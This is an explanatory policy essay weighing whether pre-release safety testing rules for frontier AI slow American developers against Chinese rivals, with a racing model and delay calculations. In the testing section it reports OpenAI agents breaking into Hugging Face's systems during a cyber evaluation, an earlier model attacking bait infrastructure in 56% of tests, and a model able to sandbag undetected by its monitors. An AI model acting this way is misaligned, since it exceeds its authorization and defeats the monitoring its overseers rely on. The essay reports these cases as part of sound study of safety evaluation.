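# Whether pre-release safety testing rules slow American AI developers against China

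## What pre-release testing rules are and what it means to slow a developer

Pre-release testing is the evaluation of an AI model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before outside users get it. No federal statute in the United States requires it, and officials, companies and researchers disagree about whether one should, at least for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The usual objection to a requirement is that if American developers have to wait for tests, reports or reviews and Chinese developers do not, the United States will lose its lead. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes President Trump as hostile to anything that could hinder an industry he considers critical for global competition. The safety accord he signed with six technology executives in September 2026 is voluntary.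 Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, told AP that oversight gets harder as the models get more powerful. Some lawmakers deny that there is a tradeoff. Representative Erin Houchin, in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, called both innovation and guardrails necessary for staying ahead of adversaries.

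Part of this disagreement is about words. "Testing rules" can mean anything from a requirement to publish a document to a government veto, and a developer can be "slow" in one way without being slow in others.

The main American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. The main Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

### From the end of training to public release

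OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a convenient example because the company published a good deal about the steps leading to its release. Most of what follows comes from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model.

A model of this kind first learns from large datasets, then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a grading system rewards good attempts. Employees start using it well before outsiders do. OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation (a check on whether it stays within what its operators have authorized) before any internal use. The company then restricted its use for a period before making it more broadly available to staff as a coding agent.

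OpenAI runs its own tests at the same time. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine V8. OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in the model's training data, so it built a second set from flaws made public after the training cutoff. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's security experts then tested the model on a hardened browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not give it hints. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and built working exploits from them.

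Outside testers also get the model before release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, examined early versions of Astra, including a "helpful-only" version that OpenAI prepares for testing so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. For the same reason, OpenAI switched off its safety filters for the capability tests. Irregular, a security firm, ran Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, but none of the seven hardest. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

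The developer then fixes the weaknesses that testing found. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections. It trained Astra to refuse more reliably. The refusal rate on a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model past its safeguards) was 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each change requires more testing, including a rerun of every jailbreak found in earlier rounds. Finally, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether they are sufficient for a launch.

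OpenAI launched Astra in stages. A limited set of organizations got it first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers to follow, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the head start was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities. Even after that, OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers. A frontier model's "release date" is therefore already somewhat loosely defined, and a rule that postpones general release may not affect limited access.

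### What testers look for

The danger that Astra could help with cyberattacks delayed it. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a stated goal. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical.

Help with biological or chemical weapons is harder to test because nobody wants to run the real experiment, so testers use substitutes. In one, scientists wrote down laboratory procedures they had used and planted errors for the model to find. Astra scored 48%, while an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36%. That counts as evidence for OpenAI's lower threshold, which concerns a novice working with a known pathogen. The higher threshold concerns an expert working on a new pathogen. For that one, OpenAI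 used tasks such as predicting which variants of a virus shell will assemble properly, and Astra stayed below the provisional marks. OpenAI says several of those marks were difficult to set.

Loss of control means a model acting outside its authorization, or evading the people and systems that monitor it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later placed bait alongside the hardest tasks from that evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, pursued the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately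 underperform without its monitors noticing, and a model with this ability could in principle also pass a test it should fail.

OpenAI also tests whether a model can speed up AI research. In one test, the model has to find the bugs in 41 of the company's past experiments. Astra solved 78% of these cases, which was below the company's threshold for concern.

### The government's own tester

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the federal body that tests frontier models. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence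 (CAISSI). The change fits a September 2026 order, described in ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST's examples do not include loss of control. CAISI also assesses foreign systems and has examined Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and, according to NIST, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

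ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It also reported that the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The center's modest resources bear on whether testing rules slow developers, since a government review can only go as fast as the reviewers can work.

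### The ladder of rules

Proposals for testing frontier models differ mainly in how much control over the release date they take from the developer. From least to most:

- Voluntary access: the developer lets the government test a model but may decline. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older agreements, Tom's Hardware reported.
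- Disclosure rule: the developer must publish or report safety plans, test results or incidents, and nobody gains the power to stop a release. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with a federal draft, are mainly of this kind.
- Compulsory testing by the developer: the company must run tests but can do so itself. China requires security assessments for certain generative AI services, as an opinion piece in the Observer points out, though these come with filings to regulators as well.
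- Outside audit: an independent body checks the developer's work. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, in the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), would have a Commerce Department official license "independent verification organizations" for the purpose.
- Review window: the government or an outside evaluator has the model for a fixed period before release. The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30 more, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.
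- Licensing: no release without approval. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime.

A review window differs from licensing when the government fails to finish its review in time. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer could then go ahead, whereas under licensing it would have to keep waiting. For a company worried about an understaffed agency, that difference may matter more than the nominal length of the review.

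Some proposals combine more than one kind of rule. The American AI Security Act would also generally require developers to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, which goes partway towards licensing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would put government evaluators inside the companies and, as Hashim and colleagues explain, let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A 2023 Senate framework, available from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal, had already proposed licenses conditional on pre-deployment testing.

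A voluntary arrangement can also become closer to a requirement in practice. The June 2026 executive order set up voluntary access and expressly disclaimed licensing. Yet OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview because the government asked it to, and released it widely after the administration gave the go-ahead. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, considers this government approval of releases in all but name. Even if that reading goes too far, a rule's wording is an imperfect guide to the delay it causes.

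### Four things "slowing" can mean

In the most literal sense, a testing rule slows a developer when it postpones a release beyond the date the developer would have chosen without the rule. Tests that the company would have run anyway add nothing to this delay, however long they take.

A second meaning is slower development of the next model. OpenAI slowed its own development in the summer of 2026. OpenAI said that after the Hugging Face incident it paused some training and held back certain larger runs for future versions of Astra until the training environment met stricter security requirements. Most testing rules apply to release and would affect development only indirectly. The SAFE AI Act is an exception because it would allow CAISI to require limits on how fast a developer's capabilities grow.

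Rules can also divert money and staff, even when a company meets every deadline. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring Astra's use of tools in outside deployments came "with significant compute cost". Computing power used for monitoring can't be used for training or serving customers.

Finally, a developer can lose customers because a rival's product arrives first or because its own safeguards are a nuisance. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, though this doesn't establish that customers would leave. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, endorsing a bill on shutdown controls in a release from the Office of Rep. Lieu, argued that developers who can monitor and switch off their agents will ship faster and win customers. That is an advocate's prediction about a different kind of rule, but it shows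 that the direction of the effect is open to dispute.

The Observer piece argues that slowing deployment is different from slowing development. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 May, after its own tests and repairs. Its engineers start using the model in-house in mid-March, and training of its successor is due to start on 1 June. A new law gives the government 30 days with each model before release. If the company may hand over a version on 1 April, while its own tests are still running, the law adds no delay. If the law requires the finished version, safeguards included, the 30 days start on 1 May and the release is delayed until 31 May. Training of the successor still starts on 1 June, because the engineers, the chips and the in-house model remain available throughout.

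The example depends on assumptions that a critic of testing rules can reasonably challenge. The company may need revenue from the first model to pay for the second, or the people who would answer the government's questions may be the ones who would have prepared the next training run. The law might also cover in-house use, as the SAFE AI Act would by requiring tests before internal as well as external deployment. The engineers in the example would then have to wait too.

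### The public gap and the internal gap

"The American lead" is similarly ambiguous. The public gap is how long the best Chinese models trail the best released American models. The internal gap is the same measure with unreleased American models included. Suppose an American developer has a model working in-house in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese developer matches it in October. The public gap is six months and the internal gap is nine.

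A rule that only postpones release affects the public gap. If the company in the earlier example is the American leader, the best model on the American market for the 30 days of May is an older one, and Chinese developers trail it by less than they would have trailed the new one. The internal gap stays the same over those 30 days, unless the delay also slows work inside the company or changes what Chinese developers can do.

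The public gap is also much easier to measure, because anyone with access can run the same tests on released models from both countries. Outsiders trying to measure the internal gap depend on what developers choose to reveal about the models they run in-house.

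## The argument that testing rules help China, premise by premise

In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an order on voluntary pre-release testing. The United States was leading China, he said, and he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", as the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). The remark skips several steps. In its strongest form, the argument against testing rules has five premises:

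1. The rules add delay or cost for American developers.
2. The amount is large enough to matter beside the American lead.
3. Chinese developers bear no equal burden.
4. Chinese progress does not slow when American releases do.
5. The ground lost to China does more harm than the testing prevents.

Premise 2 became easier to believe after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the reasoning at the time was that the United States had seemed comfortably ahead, but R1 suggested it was not, so it had to race harder or face a disastrous defeat.

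### What depends on each premise

If premise 1 is false, nothing remains of the argument except a worry about what the rule might later turn into.

If premise 1 is true and premise 2 is false, developers can still fairly complain about wasted money or lost customers, but those complaints have no bearing on the national lead. A week's delay can annoy a company but matter little to a lead that people measure in months.

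Premise 3 is more complicated than it looks because today's American lead already reflects any delay caused by the security assessments that China requires for some AI services. Even if those assessments hold up releases as much as an American rule would, leaving American companies at no regulatory disadvantage, a new American delay would still shrink the lead. To offset that loss, China would have to add a new burden of similar size, perhaps under an agreement between the two governments.

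Premise 4 is a matter of degree. If an American delay of *d* days holds Chinese developers back by a fraction *f* of that time, because they learn from American releases or copy them, the public gap shrinks by *d*(1 − *f*) days. With a 30-day delay, the gap shrinks by 15 days if *f* is one half and does not shrink if *f* is 1. The essay *America First* suggests that *f* could be substantial, since whatever slows American models would probably slow open models elsewhere too, but it describes this as speculation.

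Premise 5 could be false even if the other four are true. In that case, the United States would lose some ground to China but get something more valuable in return.

All of this depends on the rule. A disclosure rule may add no delay, while licensing by an understaffed agency may add a lot, so someone can consistently oppose licensing and support disclosure.

### Three versions of the argument

The most modest version of the argument is that rules burden developers. Adam Thierer told a House committee that American innovators were squeezed between European regulation and state mandates, and that this would deprive citizens of AI's benefits and undercut efforts to stay ahead of China. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly writes that rigid rules could "smother a fast-moving technology before its benefits are fully understood". Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress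 Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, still favors light-touch rules that address core concerns. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, raised a more concrete worry. Developers had recently released six models in three months, and a small agency with 90 days to review each one could end up with a backlog.

This version would be somewhat persuasive even if China did not exist. It depends on premise 1 and a judgment that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

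The lost-lead version depends on all five premises. David Sacks, a technology investor who was the White House AI czar until March 2026, argued for it in June in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He said that with "an FDA for AI", "we could lose this AI race to China". He estimated the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Some Democrats agree. *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, an opinion piece from Rep. Liccardo's office, predicts that slowing innovation will let China write the rules for the next century.

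Senator Ted Cruz's position has shifted. *Will AI’s Future be American?*, from the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz leads, says America "cannot afford to fall behind" and recommends the light-touch approach Washington took to the internet thirty years ago. But after Trump signed a revised testing order in June 2026, Cruz was urging Congress to "address catastrophic risk", according to Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable*.

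Sacks's objection also depends on the details. The June order cut the maximum review from 90 days to 30. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that he called this "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying releases, so he thought the shorter window made premise 1 false. In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop seeking an antitrust waiver or an approval process, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He would rely on product liability to discipline the companies. A voluntary delay shrinks the lead as much as a required delay of the same length, so by September his objection seems to have been more about who decides to slow down than about the lost time.

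The third version is that a voluntary scheme could become mandatory in practice. Sacks raised this concern before the cancelled signing and also worried that future administrations could abuse the system, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. The draft said it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, but officials could still apply pressure. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter post from June, argues that the signed order had already created "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". It cites the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 and the administration's decision to revoke public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears.

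The hardening version of the argument is about what will replace the voluntary 30-day review, so showing that the review itself imposes almost no burden doesn't refute it. The two cases from June are evidence for this version, but it's hard to know how much of the pressure came from the order, because a government alarmed by a model's hacking abilities might have acted the same way without one.

The prediction can also support the opposite policy. Frazier and Rozenshtein expect that without an orderly process in place, a White House under pressure after an AI-based cyberattack will improvise something worse. Londoño also expects harsher rules, but thinks they will follow if the administration abandons its light-touch approach now. They disagree about whether a modest rule today makes a severe one more or less likely, and a few months of experience under one administration can't settle that.

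### The case for bearing the cost

Frazier and Rozenshtein concede more to the critics than most supporters of testing do. They call a 90-day window "a real cost in a fast-moving race", since a participating developer ships later than one that stays out. They doubt that CAISI has the staff for the work, and they worry that officials who help choose the "trusted partners" for early access could favor some companies over others. They think the cyber threat justifies accepting these drawbacks, so in effect they reject premise 5 for this rule. They add that big companies may hesitate to use new models if they are unsure the models are safe, so a lack of testing could also slow adoption.

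Other defenders dispute premise 2. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the cost of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and similar proposals. He starts from the budgets of two nonprofits that test models, about $5 million and $15 million a year, and allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work. Training a model like GPT-6 might cost $25 billion or more, so the tests would add about 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him that complexity, personnel and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1%. He allows another 1% for future rules such as outside audits. If the United States could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 2% cost would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

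Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with one to two years of lead. If lead time grows with each multiplication of computing power, 2% comes to roughly three to six days. That's tiny, but it depends on expressing delay as a share of training costs, and a review window measured in time can be much longer. On Sacks's estimate, 90 days is a third to a half of the lead, and 30 days is a ninth to a sixth. Those fractions are upper bounds, because some of the window may not add delay and Chinese developers may slow down too. Still, Alexander's estimate works better for the disclosure and testing duties he had in mind than for a long review window.

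He also compares the effect of a testing delay with that of chip exports. Citing the Institute for Progress, a think tank, he says that without smuggling the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. Smuggling at the usual rate would reduce this to 10 times, and permitting direct sales of advanced chips would reduce it to about twice. Someone who worries about the lead should presumably worry about those sales first, though a testing delay could still do harm.

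Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI progress and preserve the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His plan starts with outside evaluators embedded in companies, followed by coordination among democratic countries and then globally. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) adds principles for legislation, including testing, audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He still rejects a halt and insists that authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

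Amodei accepts that Chinese projects could move ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead, according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*. He therefore wants to protect the lead by limiting chip sales, guarding against model theft, and acting against unauthorized distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. His speed limits would affect development itself, so they could shrink the internal gap far more than a rule about release would.

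### A formal model of racing

The best-known model of this problem is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its set-up. In the model, *n* teams race to build transformative AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*. If disaster occurs, every team gets zero. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* ("enmity") measures how much a team minds losing.

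Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. If it instead cuts its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, it wins and its expected payoff is about *s* − Δ. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level (up to 1) at which the leader can keep the runner-up from overtaking. With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and enmity of *e* = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

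More competitors make this worse, because the top two teams tend to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is about 42% with two teams and 67% with five. Armstrong and his coauthors were surprised to find that the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

The formula reflects a view that Sacks and Amodei share, that a larger lead leaves more room for caution. It can also show what happens if a rule binds only the leader. Take two teams, again with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, and suppose the government forces the leader to full safety. The runner-up now wins with a safety level just under 0.8. The leader loses, as opponents of the rule would predict, but the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%. The leader's expected payoff is 0.4 with or without the rule. With enmity at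 1, the rule would cut that payoff from 0.2 to zero. So even in a model where a one-sided rule makes the leader lose the race, whether the rule is a mistake depends on how bad losing is.

Several of the model's assumptions fit the dispute over testing badly. The model has one race with one finish, whereas real developers release new systems every few months and can lose the lead and regain it. Each unit of safety takes away a unit of speed, which is too harsh for tests that run alongside other work. The model also treats the teams' capabilities as independent, so a follower can't copy the leader, and premise 4 is true by assumption. Finally, it assumes that a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. That fits loss of control over a very powerful system better than an attack on American hospitals, which might do Chinese developers very little harm. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes nearly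 the opposite in its basic model, where the risk falls on the player who skipped the precautions.

Later work complicates the result about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold and share the risk of disaster. In the model, high risk rules out perpetual racing, but hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. A rule that reveals test results might therefore help, whereas in the 2016 model it could make the race more dangerous. I wouldn't put much weight on either result when judging a particular bill, but together they show that the effect of disclosure is unclear even in theory.

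*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to what their opponents had just done. If companies behave similarly, a Chinese developer that trails might cut corners whether or not the Americans test carefully, and an American company that fell behind might cut corners too. But the participants were playing an idealized game and had no customers, regulators or reputations to worry about.

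### Arguments from motive

Each side accuses the other of using the argument for its own purposes.

Some critics suspect that large developers want rules because smaller or cheaper rivals will find them harder to comply with. When Sam Altman of OpenAI appeared at a 2023 Senate hearing where licensing came up, Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI* objected that licensing would raise compliance costs, hinder competition and help China close the gap. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that large American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models reduce their commercial advantage. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei's company is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Sacks accused companies seeking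 antitrust relief of wanting to "form a cartel".

A fixed testing cost could plausibly burden developers with smaller training budgets more. A $25 million testing bill is 0.1% of the cost of a $25 billion training run and 25% of the cost of a $100 million one. But many proposals, including those Alexander discusses, apply only to the biggest companies. And an American rule would burden Chinese rivals only if it covered the models they offer to American users.

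Others suspect that companies cite China to avoid rules they would dislike anyway. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper ad in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". It also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who cited Chinese domination as AI's greatest risk in an essay against safety regulation. Alexander says industry leaders emphasize the race with China when it helps them avoid regulation, but sell China their best technology when that is profitable. He singles out Sacks, who opposed safety rules while working to loosen controls on chip exports.

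Neither accusation shows whether a premise is true. Whether a 30-day review postpones a release depends on when the review starts and what else the company has to finish, not on who gains from the answer. Companies' interests also don't predict their positions very well. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's lobbyist broadly supported the May draft, while other companies pushed to cut its 90-day window to 14 days. Self-interest could explain almost any position. A company ahead of its rivals might want a slowdown to protect its lead, or oppose one to keep its revenue growing.

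Outsiders often depend on a company's word for what compliance costs and how good its unreleased models are, so they should discount its claims on these points when they serve its interests. They can check release dates, however, without relying on the company.

### Comparing the two harms

Premise 5 requires comparing two changes in risk. The benefit of a testing rule is the chance that the required test finds a danger the developer would otherwise have missed or ignored, times the chance that someone then fixes it, times the harm this prevents. The harm from slowing American developers is the resulting increase in the chance that Chinese developers overtake them in some capability that matters, times the damage that follows. All the harm AI might do and all the harm of Chinese dominance are the wrong quantities to compare, because a 30-day review won't prevent all of the first or cause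 all of the second.

The size of the second harm is especially unclear. According to Kumari, Trump has said "Whoever wins AI wins", but this doesn't define winning. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Anthropic holds that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the rules and norms for AI. It also says a government could deploy new military capabilities quickly. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes the assumption that adoption would be almost immediate. If adoption takes years, a few weeks' difference in model releases matters much less.

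The two harms are also hard to weigh against each other because they affect each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, so protecting the lead can raise the risk of an accident. But the risk could also rise if a less careful developer took the lead. And for anyone who treats either outcome as infinitely bad, a tiny change in its probability outweighs everything else.

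Some invented numbers help show what people disagree about. Amodei fears that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could soon cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a testing rule cut the chance of a $200 billion loss by one percentage point, it would be worth $2 billion. Suppose the rule also shortened the American lead by 15 days, and this raised the chance of China overtaking by a tenth of a percentage point. Premise 5 would then be true only if being overtaken cost more than $2 trillion. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe might accept that figure, but the threshold would be far higher if 15 days changed the odds by much less than a tenth of a point.

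## How long testing takes and how much of it delays a release

Whether testing rules add delay (Premise 1) depends on how long the tests take and how much other work the company still has to finish before release.

### From six months to a few days

OpenAI says it spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving people days to test its newer models. Testing time has probably fallen, but comparing these figures exaggerates the drop, because OpenAI's six months included fixing problems, while the newspaper was describing the time testers had to run evaluations. A company could give testers a week and still spend months training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

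Government testers have become more involved since then. In July 2025 CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its user, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI post. The center used this access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version and found new vulnerabilities. Because the attacks came after the release, they can't have delayed it, but customers were already using a product with those vulnerabilities.

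By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Avcıoğlu (2026) reports that developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Such a version can be ready before the safeguards are, so tests of dangerous capabilities can start early, although tests of the safeguards themselves still have to wait. The agreements that Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026 also allow assessments after release.

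Staged launches also make it harder to say when pre-release testing ends, because testing can continue while a small group of customers is already using the model.

### Recent releases

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to roughly 100 approved organizations for two weeks, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* by AI governance consultant De Mooy (2026). De Mooy noted that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. Anthropic had also restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of concerns about its ability to find software vulnerabilities on its own, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

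Axios reported that OpenAI promised wider availability "in the coming days" at the limited launch of GPT-6 Astra. By then, OpenAI had worked on refusals and jailbreaks, tightened the isolation of its internal systems, encrypted saved copies of the model and extended its monitoring to the model's full reasoning and actions.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in a second post.

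A dash in the table marks something unknown.

| Model | Outside testers' access: start and length | Limited release | Wider release | Reported fixes before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Some early access for CAISI; dates — | — | July 2025 | — |
| Claude Mythos Preview | — | By June 2026 | — | — |
| GPT-5.6 | — | June 2026 | About two weeks later | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before release; dates — | 3 September 2026 | Promised within days | Cyber safeguards, refusals, jailbreak repairs |
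| Gemini 4 Argon | — | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | — |

The table omits Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 because their testing columns would be blank. Even for the models it includes, the column on testers' access has no usable dates, so readers can't tell whether testers had a model for three days or three months.

The time between limited and wider release is easier to measure: about two weeks for GPT-5.6 and 13 days for Argon. The Argon case shows why these figures could overstate or understate the delay caused by government testing. On the day of the announcement, Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reported that Google was working with the US government to offer it access, and that the wider release would come only after testing with government agencies and a small pool of partners.

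If Google would otherwise have opened Argon to paying customers on 30 September, testing delayed it by 13 days. If Google needed those 13 days anyway for tests with its own partners, government testing may not have delayed the release at all. Agencies may also have had the model before the announcement, and Google may have postponed the announcement itself, in which case the delay was longer than 13 days. The dates are consistent with all three possibilities.

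The two-week delay for GPT-5.6 is better evidence, because OpenAI limited that launch at the government's request. It is probably the closest thing to a measured delay from government involvement. But it is a single case from the weeks after the June order, before the White House had settled on a procedure. The approved organizations had the model throughout, so only others had to wait.

A "wider release" can still exclude some users. According to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*, free users of Gemini still could not use Argon after 13 October. Google presumably excluded them for commercial reasons, not because of testing.

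### Calculating the added delay

To work out how much delay a rule adds, count from the day the developer hands over the model. Let *R* be the days of review, *F* the days of fixes that the developer makes only because of the review, and *W* the days of other launch work that it can do in parallel. Then:

added delay = the larger of 0 and (*R* + *F* − *W*)

Suppose a developer has 21 days of launch work left, such as running its own tests and preparing enough computing power for customers. The figures here are illustrative because developers don't publish the real ones.

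| Review (days) | Fixes (days) | Parallel work (days) | Added delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 21 | 9 |
| 30 | 10 | 21 | 19 |
| 90 | 0 | 21 | 69 |

Tripling the window from 30 to 90 days multiplies the added delay by almost eight, from 9 days to 69, because the amount of parallel work stays the same. At the low end of David Sacks's estimate, the American lead is six months, so the added delay rises from about 5% of the lead to about 38%. The length of the window, which was disputed in the spring of 2026, therefore makes a practical difference. Some companies had wanted 14 days, which in this example would add no delay even with a week of fixes.

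Sacks's view that a 30-day window would not delay releases in effect assumes that developers have at least 30 days of other work to do at the same time. That could be true for some releases. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, written for the law firm Skadden, that the window "may extend development-to-release timelines", and they advise developers to plan for it.

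Estimates based on the average developer can also understate the average delay. If three releases have 7, 21 and 35 days of parallel work, a 30-day review delays them by 23, 9 and 0 days, or about 11 days on average. Using the average of 21 days of parallel work would give only 9, because it counts the third release's 5 spare days against the other releases' delays. A short review period may therefore be a nuisance for a company that ships soon after training, even if it is harmless for one with a long launch process.

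#### When the clock starts

*W* depends heavily on when the developer may hand over the model. In the earlier example of a release planned for 1 May, *W* was 30 days for a handover on 1 April and zero for one on 1 May. A rule that lets reviewers start with an unfinished version could therefore delay a release far less than a rule with a shorter window that requires the final one.

De Mooy says the GPT-5.6 episode left undefined when the review clock starts, what justifies extending a review, and what happens when time runs out. She argues that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether its model will face review. With that much notice, a company could schedule other work during the review. A secret threshold makes this harder, and a company that learns late that its model is covered may have already finished the work it could have done in parallel.

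Developers can do some preparation before a model is ready. Levi and colleagues advise them to assess their models' cyber capabilities themselves and to obtain the security clearances their staff may need for classified evaluations. A company that starts the paperwork only when the model is ready could lose time before testing even begins.

#### Which fixes count

*F* should include only repairs that the developer made before release because of the review. OpenAI chose to work on Astra's safeguards, so the time that took belongs in the baseline, not in the delay from a rule. If a government reviewer had found another serious flaw, the time to repair it would count toward *F*.

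It would be odd to treat such repairs simply as a burden, though. *F* is zero when a review finds nothing and might be large when a review prevents a disaster. A critic could object that reviewers demand pointless changes, but would need to know something about the changes to argue that.

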